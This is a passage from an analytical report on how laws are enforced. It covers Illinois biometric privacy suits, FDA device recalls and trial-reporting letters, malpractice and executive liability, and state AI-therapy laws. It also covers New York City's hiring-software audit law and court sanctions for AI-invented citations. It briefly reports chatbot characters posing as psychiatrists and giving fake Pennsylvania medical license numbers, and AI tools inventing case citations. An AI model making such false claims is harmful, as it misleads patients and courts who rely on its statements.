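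The size of an award depends on how courts count violations. BNSF, a freight railway, required truck drivers to scan their fingerprints to enter its yards. In 2022 a jury found 45,600 violations, one per driver, and at $5,000 each the award was $228 million. The judge later set the award aside, and the railway settled for $75 million, about $1,600 per driver.

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the restaurant chain White Castle, that each finger scan was a separate violation. The chain estimated that claims by its 9,500 current and former employees could cost it $17 billion. That is about $1.8 million per person, which someone who scanned a finger twice a shift would reach in under four years at $1,000 per scan. But the court said that judges could award less and that nothing in the law authorized damages that would destroy a business.

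The legislature responded in August 2024 by amending the law to allow each person only one recovery for repeated collection by the same method. Under that limit, damages for White Castle's 9,500 workers would total $9.5 million for negligence, or $47.5 million for reckless or intentional violations. Lower courts had mostly applied the amendment only to new cases, according to WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Weighs in on Critical BIPA Retroactivity Question* (2026). On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court reversed them and applied the amendment to pending cases too, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026).

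Illinois biometric filings fell from 427 in 2024 to 150 in 2025, according to figures from the law firm Duane Morris in TMA News' *Illinois’ Biometric Law Update leads to Dramatic Drop in Lawsuit Filings*. The 2024 amendment may not explain the whole fall, since lawyers cited in Lexology's *BIPA complaints fall after 2024 amendment, but privacy risks remain* (2025) said other factors contributed. Pierson's *Illinois’ Newly Tamed Biometric Privacy Law Still Has Teeth* describes a new surge in suits in 2026, with Microsoft and Walmart among the defendants.

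### Who gains from the suits

Business groups argue that these cases enrich lawyers and punish companies for missing paperwork. The Duane Morris review calls them "mass litigation untethered from real harm". The drop in filings gives the argument some support, because a change to the damages formula should not have removed almost two-thirds of the cases if lawyers had been choosing them by how badly companies treated people. White Castle's potential damages also bore no relation to any injury its workers had suffered.

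The complaint that the law mainly produces paperwork is largely correct for time clocks. An employer can comply by publishing a policy and getting a signature, then keep scanning fingers as before. A worker who needs the job can hardly refuse to sign. Workers brought most of the federal cases, and their suits probably produced more consent forms than changes in how employers keep time, although the forms do tell workers how long the company will keep their data.

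A photo on a consumer service may show someone who has never used the service and can't consent to it. Facebook could not solve that problem with a form, which is one reason the same requirement was more disruptive for Tag Suggestions than for a time clock. Nobody can replace a fingerprint after a data breach, so a rule that required proof of loss would often apply too late.

Lawyers earned large fees, but not always at the expense of the people they represented. In the Facebook case they received $97.5 million, 15% of the settlement fund, while users who filed claims got nearly $400 each. Private lawyers can also earn fees from public enforcement. Texas hired Norton Rose Fulbright (2025) for its cases against Google, and the settlement money goes to the state rather than to the Texans whose data Google collected.

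Fixed damages are most useful where a violation affects many people slightly, which is where Shavell expected ordinary lawsuits to fail. If a law gave each rejected applicant $1,000 when an employer used unaudited hiring software, an employer that rejected 100,000 applicants could owe $100 million, enough to interest a law firm even if no applicant could prove a loss. The law would work only if applicants learned about the software. In Illinois, workers knew they had pressed a finger on a scanner. Fensom and colleagues also found a growing number of cases over voiceprints, many involving chatbots, call centers and AI assistants, where callers may not realize that software has analyzed their voice.

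## Observational studies in medicine: product approval, professional licensing and liability

All five mechanisms can apply to a single artificial heart valve. The maker needs government approval to sell it, must allow factory inspections and can be sued by injured patients. Its executives can go to prison, and its employees can earn a reward for reporting fraud. The surgeon who implants the valve can lose their medical license. Researchers can therefore study each mechanism within one industry, though mostly from records, because nobody assigns approvals or lawsuits at random.

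### How the FDA clears, inspects and recalls devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts devices by risk. The riskiest, such as heart valves, need premarket approval, which normally requires clinical trials. Most moderate-risk devices take an easier route called 510(k), in which the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA "clears" these devices instead of approving them. Nearly all AI-enabled devices, such as software that flags possible strokes on a scan, reach the market through 510(k), which does not require companies to test the devices prospectively on patients.

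Once a device is on sale, FDA investigators normally inspect the plant that makes it every two years. If the device proves faulty, the company usually starts the recall itself, under the agency's supervision. The company may take the device back, repair it, relabel it or update its software, so recalls include both withdrawn products and changed features.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, compared 4,767 inspections with 2,863 recalls from 2,244 device plants between 2000 and 2006. A poor inspection result reliably predicted a recall, but not when the same investigator kept returning to a plant. Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?* reports that the risk of a recall rose 57% after an investigator's third audit of a firm. According to INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a release from the journal's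 publisher, rotating investigators would reduce recalls by 100 a year, or 20%.

Ball told Cutting Tool Engineering that earlier research had counted violations, which can fall either because a plant improves or because a familiar investigator stops noticing things. Recalls are harder to manipulate, but companies start most of them, and a conscientious company may recall a product that a careless one would leave on sale. The FDA also doesn't assign investigators to plants at random, so the 20% is a projection from a correlation. The results show only whether investigators recognize the plants that will have trouble, not whether inspections make devices safer. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, FDA investigators don't depend on the plants for their pay, so familiarity may be a bigger problem for them than a conflict of interest.

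*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that companies had recalled 60 of 950 AI devices, some of them several times, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 involved wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices, and 108 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for the others.

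Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that companies had recalled 43 of the 903 devices they studied.

| AI devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical performance study reported | 505 | 2.6% |
| No clinical performance study | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software only | 664 | 2.1% |
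| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

In the first two rows, the recall risk is two-thirds lower for devices tested on patients, but most of that gap disappears once Ren and colleagues account for other differences between the devices. For a typical device with no safety reports against it, they estimate a one-year recall risk of 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one, and the margins of error overlap almost entirely. The same adjustment weakens the gap between software and hardware much less. Requiring clinical evidence before sale would probably prevent some recalls, but 43 cases are too few to estimate how many.

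The low figure for pure software may be misleading, because Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies had not labeled as recalls. A developer can correct a faulty model overnight without notifying anyone, so recall records may miss the most faults in the products that most resemble chatbots. Conversely, the records may exaggerate how faulty publicly traded companies' devices are. These companies made 53% of the devices in Lee's sample and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors push them to launch too early, but large companies also sell more units and may be better at finding their own mistakes.

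Approval gives a regulator the most power just before a product goes on sale. The FDA often lets a company start selling a product on condition that it completes further studies, and *The FDA requires follow-up studies for drugs and devices* (Hilzenrath, 2026) reports that hundreds of these studies are behind schedule. The agency can fine a company that neglects a required study. Its heavier sanction is to withdraw the product, which it is understandably slow to do when patients are using it.

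### A duty to publish that nobody enforced

Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, within a year of completion. Sponsors that don't can be fined about $10,000 a day. A detailed rule took effect in January 2017, and the first results under it were due a year later.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked every trial that was due to report results. Of 4,209 trials, 40.9% had reported on time and 63.8% had reported at all, according to HealthDay News (2020). DeVito and colleagues found that compliance was not improving and thought this was probably because regulators did not enforce the law. The FDA had never fined anyone for breaking it.

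A penalty that is never imposed has an expected value of zero, so Becker's condition predicts that no sponsor would report. Two in five still reported on time, which resembles the Harrington paradox in pollution control. Companies have the most money at stake in an unfavorable result, and so the most reason to hide one. Yet Cardiac Interventions Today (2020) reports that universities, hospitals and governments broke the rule far more often than companies did, and that trials sponsored by the US government were the least likely to report on time. One reason may be that drug companies employ staff to handle FDA filings, while a university department may not.

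In 2026, FDA Commissioner Marty Makary accused companies of suppressing unfavorable results. Wicks and Clissold (2026), lawyers in the field, mostly blame missed deadlines, staff turnover and sponsors that no longer exist in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. The cause matters for enforcement because a letter is enough to correct an oversight but may not be enough to make a company report a result it wants to hide.

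To enforce ClinicalTrials.gov reporting requirements, the FDA first sends a sponsor a "Pre-Notice" letter warning that it will check again in 30 days. Ramachandran, Morten and Ross (2021), in *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements*, used freedom of information requests to obtain all the Pre-Notices sent from 2013 to April 2021. Of the 57 sponsors that received one about missing results, more than 90% had posted the results by August 2021, typically about three weeks after the letter. The next step is a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and the first three sponsors to receive one all posted their results within a month.

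There was no comparison group and the FDA picked the recipients, so some might have reported anyway, though the median response time of three weeks makes that unlikely for most. The response rate was higher than the 76% that German researchers got with their most effective letter to website owners, and the FDA, unlike the researchers, could impose a fine. Curtin, Wiltshire and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight*, found that formal notices brought faster results than Pre-Notices, and that sponsors acted sooner when the FDA wrote sooner. The study covered only 32 cases, and most of its authors belong to a group that campaigns for stricter enforcement.

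The letters worked on the sponsors that received them but had little visible effect on others. Ramachandran and colleagues put the number of trials with missing results at almost 3,000, so the FDA had written about roughly one in fifty. The agency also kept Pre-Notices private at the time, so other sponsors could hardly learn from them. OSHA's press releases, by contrast, reached the neighbors of the company it had fined.

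Enforcement has grown since then, from a low base. By Wicks and Clissold's count, the FDA had sent 232 Pre-Notices and eight formal notices by April 2026. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reports two more formal notices in October, to Duchesnay and Addex. The fines column in the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* table of notices is empty, and RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, also reports no fines in the past five years. An internal FDA analysis found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. That is lower than the 36% in DeVito's data, but the two samples differ too much for this to be strong evidence of improvement.

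On 30 March 2026 the agency sent a larger round of reminders, to more than 2,200 sponsors about over 3,000 trials. If it had written to a random half of the sponsors first, it could have measured the effect of the reminders.

Posting results is also easy to demand. The law requires the document itself, posting costs the sponsor little compared with the trial, and anyone can check the registry. Rules that require AI companies to publish safety reports share these features, so a letter may well be enough to get a missing report published. The evidence on posting is a much weaker guide to whether a letter would make a company change the model that the report describes.

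### What lawsuits changed

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure on the label. He and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that federal law blocked their claims, because a state jury can't require a safer design than the one the FDA approved. Patients can still sue a company that departs from the approved design or label. The ruling covers only devices with premarket approval. The FDA spent an average of about 1,200 hours reviewing each of these, compared with about 20 for a 510(k) clearance. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had already let patients sue over devices cleared through 510(k).

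A simple comparison of injuries between the devices that *Riegel* protects from most lawsuits and those still exposed to them would be meaningless, because the protected devices are riskier to begin with. The date of the ruling is also of limited help, because most federal appeals courts that had considered the question were already blocking such suits before 2008. *Riegel* does show that the law gives a company protection from most lawsuits in return for passing a demanding review. Makers of AI devices have mostly taken a cheaper route to market, so they remain open to suits.

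Malpractice law offers better experiments, since states have changed their rules at different times. Many states once judged doctors by local custom, then switched to a national standard. Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena studied these switches in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (2016). Where local practice had been worse than the national norm, the switch raised the legal standard, and hospital records suggest that care improved. Care did not get worse where the switch lowered the standard, or when states capped damages for pain and suffering.

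Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black (2022) reached a different conclusion about caps in *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law*. They compared hospitals in five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with hospitals in states that did not. Preventable complications gradually became more common after the caps, including kinds that rarely lead to a lawsuit. This suggests that care became laxer overall, rather than that doctors weighed the risk of a lawsuit for each procedure.

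The two studies are hard to reconcile. Zabinski and Black looked at complications inside hospitals over the years after a single wave of reforms, while Frakes and Jena covered decades of reforms with broader measures of quality. A gradual decline is easy to miss. The wider literature tends to support Frakes and Jena on caps. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello et al., 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that greater liability was mostly not associated with better care.

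Insurance probably explains part of this. Malpractice insurers tend to set premiums by specialty and region, so a careful surgeon and a careless one may pay similar amounts, which fits Shavell's warning about insurers that can't observe care. The more encouraging result, about the national standard, came from a change in what courts expected doctors to do, not in how much a victim could collect. If the same holds for AI, a ruling on what testing a reasonable developer would do could change developers' behavior more than a larger award.

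Lawsuits can also stop companies from making useful products. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, 2022) examines what happened after a jaw implant made by a small company, Vitek, began to fail. Vitek went bankrupt in 1990 and could not pay damages, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent heavily on its defense. It and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents for implants fell by about a third compared with patents for other medical devices, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect the suppliers.

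A patent count doesn't measure whether the missing implants would have been safe. An earlier paper by Galasso and Luo, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), found the opposite effect, with about 14% fewer medical device patents in states that capped malpractice damages. Doctors who worry less about lawsuits seem to want fewer devices that reduce risk. So liability encouraged invention when it fell on the people who chose the equipment, but discouraged it when it fell on a distant supplier that gained almost nothing from the sale. A general-purpose AI developer whose model is used in a small company's medical app is in a position similar to DuPont's. If the app's maker can't pay damages, plaintiffs may sue the developer instead, and the developer may respond by refusing to serve medical customers at all.

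### Employees who report and executives who answer for it

The False Claims Act gives health care workers an unusually strong version of the labor complaint. An employee who knows that a company has billed the government dishonestly can sue on the government's behalf and keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* (Leder-Luis, 2023) measures how Medicare spending changed after several large whistleblower cases. Defendants paid about $1.9 billion in settlements, and spending on the disputed treatments fell by nearly $19 billion over five years.

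That is a large effect for any enforcement mechanism, and it reached providers that nobody had sued. But the estimate comes from successful cases chosen for study, so the average complaint achieves less. It also measures billing rather than health, and some patients may have lost care they needed. Billing data makes this kind of fraud easy to trace once an insider has explained it, and the reward gives the insider a reason to take the risk. An engineer who reports a safety problem at an AI company usually has no comparable data to support the report and no reward for making it.

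Executives can face criminal liability under the Park doctrine. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 36,000 employees, when FDA inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Although he had delegated the cleaning to subordinates, the Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250, in *United States v. Park* (1975). The prosecution did not have to prove that he took part in the violation or intended it, only that his position gave him the authority to prevent or correct it and that he failed to do so. An executive can avoid conviction by showing that prevention was impossible.

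A first offense without intent to defraud carries up to a year in prison. Four executives of the device maker Synthes pleaded guilty in 2009 after the company ran unauthorized trials of a bone cement in spinal surgery, during which three patients died. The executives were sentenced to five to nine months. Three executives of Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, pleaded guilty in 2007 over the drug's marketing and paid $34.5 million between them. They avoided prison, but the health department barred them from federal health programs for 12 years, which for a career drug executive is much like losing a license. An appeals court later told the department to justify the length of the ban.

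Prosecutors use the Park doctrine sparingly, and lawyers' accounts of it repeatedly cite the same few companies. The FDA promised more cases in 2010 and published criteria for choosing them the next year, but they have remained rare. Nobody has shown that other executives took more care after these prosecutions, and with so few cases it would be very hard to show. The doctrine falls between the two prison rules that Segerson and Tietenberg compared, because it can make a careful executive liable, but not one who could not have prevented the violation.

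The Park doctrine does remove one obstacle that would otherwise make prosecuting AI executives almost hopeless. In a large company, the person who knew about a danger is rarely the person who could have stopped the release. Under the doctrine, prosecutors must show that an executive could have stopped it, but not that the executive knew about the danger. The doctrine applies to makers of medical AI because food and drug law covers them, but that law doesn't cover the developer of an ordinary chatbot unless it markets the chatbot as a medical device.

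### What medical boards achieve

Licensing boards have the strongest sanction available against an individual, and research on them mostly concerns how unevenly they use it. John Alexander Harris and Elena Byhoff (2017), in *Variations by State in Physician Disciplinary Actions by US Medical Licensure Boards*, found a roughly fourfold difference between the states with the highest and lowest rates of discipline. Doctors in one state are unlikely to be four times as dangerous as those in another, so most of the difference probably comes from how the boards act.

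Discipline short of removal doesn't reliably reform doctors. In *Sanctions and Recidivism*, Darren Grant and Kelly Alfred (2007) found that doctors whom a board had sanctioned were far more likely than their colleagues to be sanctioned again later. This could mean that reprimands fail to deter, or that boards are good at identifying doctors who will keep causing trouble and then watch them closely. Either way, licensing protects patients mainly when the board revokes a license, which can take years, as it does in California.

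No one seems to have established whether strict medical boards make doctors in general practice more carefully (general deterrence). States are hard to compare because those with strict boards may also have more complaints, better records or different patients. Before-and-after comparisons are also harder than for caps on damages, because boards don't change their policies as sharply as legislatures change a cap.

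### Licensing law meets the AI therapist

Licensing departments have started to police software as well as people. Illinois acted early, with a law in force since August 2025 that forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may not let AI make therapeutic decisions or talk to clients therapeutically. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, a guide from an app maker, lists the penalties in several states:

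| State | What the law restricts | Maximum penalty per violation | Who enforces it | Can users sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy by AI without a licensed professional | $10,000 | Professional licensing department | No |
| Nevada | AI that poses as a therapist or doctor, or is built to do their mental health work | $15,000 | Public health division | No |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 | State, under consumer protection law | Yes |
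| Utah | Selling users' health data, or using their messages to target ads | $2,500 | Consumer protection division | No |

Rhode Island copied the Illinois law almost word for word in June 2026, and Vermont passed its own version the same month. Counts of these laws vary. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) adds Colorado and Maine and omits Utah, which regulates such chatbots but permits them.

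As with the state's biometric law, the maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. It would be a trivial $10,000 if Illinois treated an unlawful app as a single violation, but $50 million if it counted each of 5,000 users. A licensed therapist has more to fear from losing the license than from the fine, just as lawyers who file AI-made errors have more to fear from a court than from the cost of the filing. That deterrent does not apply to the app's developer, who has no license.

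Some companies changed course before any penalty. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, a therapy chatbot, had blocked users in Illinois, while another app, Earkick, stayed available there but dropped therapy and medical terms from its description of itself. The change in wording matters because these laws restrict wording too. It is unclear whether anyone in Illinois is safer, since a person who can't open Ash can still use a general-purpose chatbot, which may be worse at handling their worries.

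On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board sued the company behind Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, for practicing medicine without a license. The state relied on a decades-old medical practice law rather than a new one (Duane Morris, *No AI Law, No Problem*). According to Fortune (2026), an investigator from the state's licensing agency had opened an account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many characters. The Shapiro Administration called the suit the first such action by a governor.

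Licensing law works better than private lawsuits against hidden or scattered harm. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) cites a provision under which the board need not show that anyone was injured. The board asked for a court order to stop the conduct, not damages, so it didn't have to estimate the harm from bad advice in dollars. It also didn't need a patient's complaint, because its own investigator could pose as a patient. Anyone with an account can repeat that test, which makes it one of the cheapest audits an AI regulator could run.

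The lawsuit did not quickly stop characters on other services from claiming to be licensed doctors. A month later, a reporter tried the same approach on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI, and characters on all five gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI*). That was soon after the suit, and no court had yet ruled against Character.AI, so rivals may have been waiting for the outcome. The board could sue each company in turn, but users write many of these characters and can recreate a banned psychiatrist character under another name the same day.

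## Compliance counts under AI laws already in force

New York's state auditors and two groups of researchers have checked how employers responded to New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city enacted it in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

### What the law asks of employers

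The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, according to the text in AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), part of an archive of AI laws. An employer that uses such a tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city must do three things:

- Have an independent auditor test the tool for bias by sex and race no more than a year before using it.
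- Post a summary of the results on its website.
- Tell candidates who live in the city about the tool, and what it assesses, at least ten business days before using it.

The main result in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. DCWP's guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that employers don't have to take any particular action on a bad result, though other discrimination laws still apply. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the software and comply fully with this law, so compliance guarantees only a published document, the lowest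 rung on the ladder of outcomes.

The Rules of the City of New York set the penalty at $375 for a first violation, $1,350 for a second and $1,500 after that. Each day of unaudited use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to notify a candidate. On one reading, an employer that never notified 10,000 applicants could owe as much as $15 million. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, considered the law unclear on what counts as one violation and put the maximum at $547,500 a year.

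Employers also decide for themselves whether the law applies to them. Under DCWP's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could buy the same software, and only the one that gives the score the most weight would need an audit. Applicants can't see how an employer weighs the score, and the law provides no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

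### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices from 391 employers, most of which had hired Cornell graduates. The students searched as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

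Those 14 are about 5% of the 267 employers, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many of the 267 used a covered tool. The rate was about 5% if all of them did, about 26% if one in five did, and 100% if only those 14 did. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance" and list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website.

| Why an outsider finds nothing | Has the employer broken the law? |
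|---|---|
| It doesn't use a covered tool | No |
| It uses one but hasn't heard of the law | Yes |
| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but decided not to post it | Yes |
| It notifies applicants by email or post | Not by doing so, but it must still post the audit |
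| It posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the posting must be clear and conspicuous |

There is some evidence for several of these. When the researchers contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. In a companion study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down an audit that reported ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs. Dropping a tool because of the law is a larger change than posting a report, but a count of posted audits would not distinguish this employer from one that ignored the law.

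An employer has a good reason to pay for an audit and then hide it. Publishing a ratio below 0.8 gives evidence to a rejected applicant's lawyer or the EEOC, and a discrimination suit can cost more than the city's fines. Kaplow and Shavell's model of self-reporting would predict that employers hide such audits. Wright and colleagues suggest that a safe harbor, which would give some legal protection to employers that publish, would change this incentive. It would also take evidence away from applicants with genuine claims, so a city that adopted one would get more honest audits but weaker private suits.

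### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent more than a year collecting every audit they could find for *Auditing the Audits*. By November 2024 they had 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organizations. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies. An industry report says that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications, but much of that software may fall outside the law.

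The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers may have broken the law or stopped using the tool. Some organizations posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, erasing the earlier results, so comparing years requires saving each audit before it is replaced.

More than half of the audits (53%) included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers published some unfavorable results. In Wright's smaller sample, only nine of 386 ratios were that low. The two findings are compatible because the reports in Wright's sample averaged about 30 ratios each, and a report needs only one low ratio to count toward the 53%.

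The audits are often too weak to detect bias. In 83% of them, the sex or race of some applicants was missing, and in several it was missing for most applicants. Under the extreme assumption that all the unidentified applicants belonged to a single group, 70% of the reported ratios could really have been below 0.8. A milder assumption reduces the figure to 28%. Some auditors used invented applicants with randomly generated scores. Those scores have no connection to race or sex, so such a test would be very unlikely to find bias in any tool.

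DCWP also lets auditors pool results from several employers and different types of job, which can hide a disparity in one job. Suppose software screens 100 men and 100 women for each of two jobs. It advances 50 men and 30 women for the first job, a ratio of 0.6, and 40 men and 50 women for the second. The combined figures are 90 men and 80 women, a ratio of 0.89, which hides the disparity in the first job. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reports a Stanford study of how tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role. Pooling also means that the results an employer publishes may include other employers' data. Gerchick and colleagues concluded that reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably included numbers from the same analyses.

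### One violation or seventeen

DCWP's then commissioner said in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for work on the law. She said it took an "education-first approach" and had not received many complaints.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the first two years of enforcement. Auditors phoned the city's 311 helpline posing as people with complaints about hiring software, and 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. DCWP had not looked into why it received so few complaints.

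DCWP reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors reviewed the same 32 and found 17 potential violations, all unproven, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data or the way companies had posted the results. DLA Piper notes that the agency did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

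Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had already published an audit supplied all 32 companies. Employers that had published nothing were not checked. The review found about one potential violation for every two companies, even though these employers had made the most visible effort to comply.

DCWP accepted ten of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and live demonstrations of hiring tools. It refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. The agency cited limited resources and said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But it waits for complaints and its helpline loses most of them, so it would be unlikely to have such evidence even if non-compliance were widespread.

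WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes ten months under a new DCWP commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The agency has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and the law firm advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasizes enforcing existing laws. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under Local Law 144 when they published in 2025. If DCWP now begins to fine employers, repeating the Cornell count would give a fair estimate of what enforcement adds, because the text of the law will be the same.

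### Why complaints miss a hidden violation

DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and the reason they suspect a violation. An employer that never sends a notice withholds most of that information. An employer that does nothing is therefore harder to report, and less likely to draw a complaint, than one that posts a flawed audit.

Suppose one in ten rejected applicants suspects that software was involved, and one in ten of those has heard of the law. Suppose also that they complain to an agency as often as workers with a wage violation do (1.4%), and that three-quarters of complaints are misrouted, as the test calls were. DCWP would receive one complaint for roughly every 29,000 rejections. An employer that rejected 3,000 people a year could expect about one complaint every ten years, and the penalty for a first violation is $375. The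 first two figures are guesses, but even if the true complaint rate were ten times higher, the employer would face only about one complaint a year.

Workers do complain to DCWP about violations they can see. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Fair Workweek complaint statistics for recent years* (2025), the agency received 206 complaints in 2024 under the city's rules on predictable work schedules. The New York City Comptroller counted 291 complaints about sick and safe leave in the year to June 2020 and 178 in the following year.

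Letters might work better than waiting for complaints, as they did for missing trial results and German websites, but DCWP doesn't know whom to write to. The FDA could look up overdue trials in a public registry and the German researchers could scan websites, but DCWP has no register of employers that use hiring software. If the city required every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool, failing to declare would be a violation the agency could detect. Employers could still lie, but a false declaration is easier to punish than a disputed interpretation of "substantially assist".

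Self-reporting also has limits. New York City relies on its agencies to report the AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026). A city spokesperson answered criticism from state auditors by pointing to the record number of tools in the latest annual report. That number can rise because agencies report more honestly or because they use more AI.

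DCWP has also proposed rules on AI chatbots. If the rules require a company to tell customers that they are talking to software, the agency could check compliance by opening a chat, much as Pennsylvania's investigator did with Character.AI. It would not need a complaint or the company's internal records.

### Lawyers who file invented citations

When a lawyer cites a court decision that an AI system made up, the violation is unusually easy to detect because the opposing lawyers and the judge have good reason to look up each citation. If easy detection and punishment were enough to prevent such incidents, they should have become rarer.

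Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list of court decisions that deal with AI-invented material (profiled in Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The earliest count below comes from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the next two from Charlotin's list, and the latest from Vaquill AI (2026).

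| Date | Cases on the list | New cases per month |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | 149 | 39 (in May 2025) |
| Late April 2026 | 1,352 | About 114 since June 2025 |
| Mid-May 2026 | 1,455 | About 136 since late April |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | About 153 since mid-May |

The monthly rate roughly quadrupled in just over a year. Courts were penalizing lawyers during this period, though not consistently. One judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on AI, but still granted part of the motion, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A Delaware judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on two lawyers and spared a third, who had received the brief at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A Massachusetts judge removed a lawyer from the case and ordered a payment of up to $10,000 toward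 the other side's costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

The harshest of these sanctions came from a federal judge in New York, who ended the case over a lawyer's false citations. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that the judge then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the opposing lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. The judge noted that the lawyer had given those lawyers the "runaround" when they first asked for the money. Such payments give opponents another reason to check citations, much as rewards encourage health care whistleblowers to look for violations.

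The rising count doesn't show whether sanctions failed, because no one seems to have measured how many filings involve AI. If lawyers and litigants used AI for four times as many filings in mid-2026 as in May 2025, the risk per AI-assisted filing stayed the same, and if use grew faster, the risk fell. The count also depends on detection, since Charlotin lists cases when they come to light, which may be long after the filing, and judges have probably become better at spotting invented citations. The list leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before any judge ruled on them, and it includes a few cases where AI use was only alleged.

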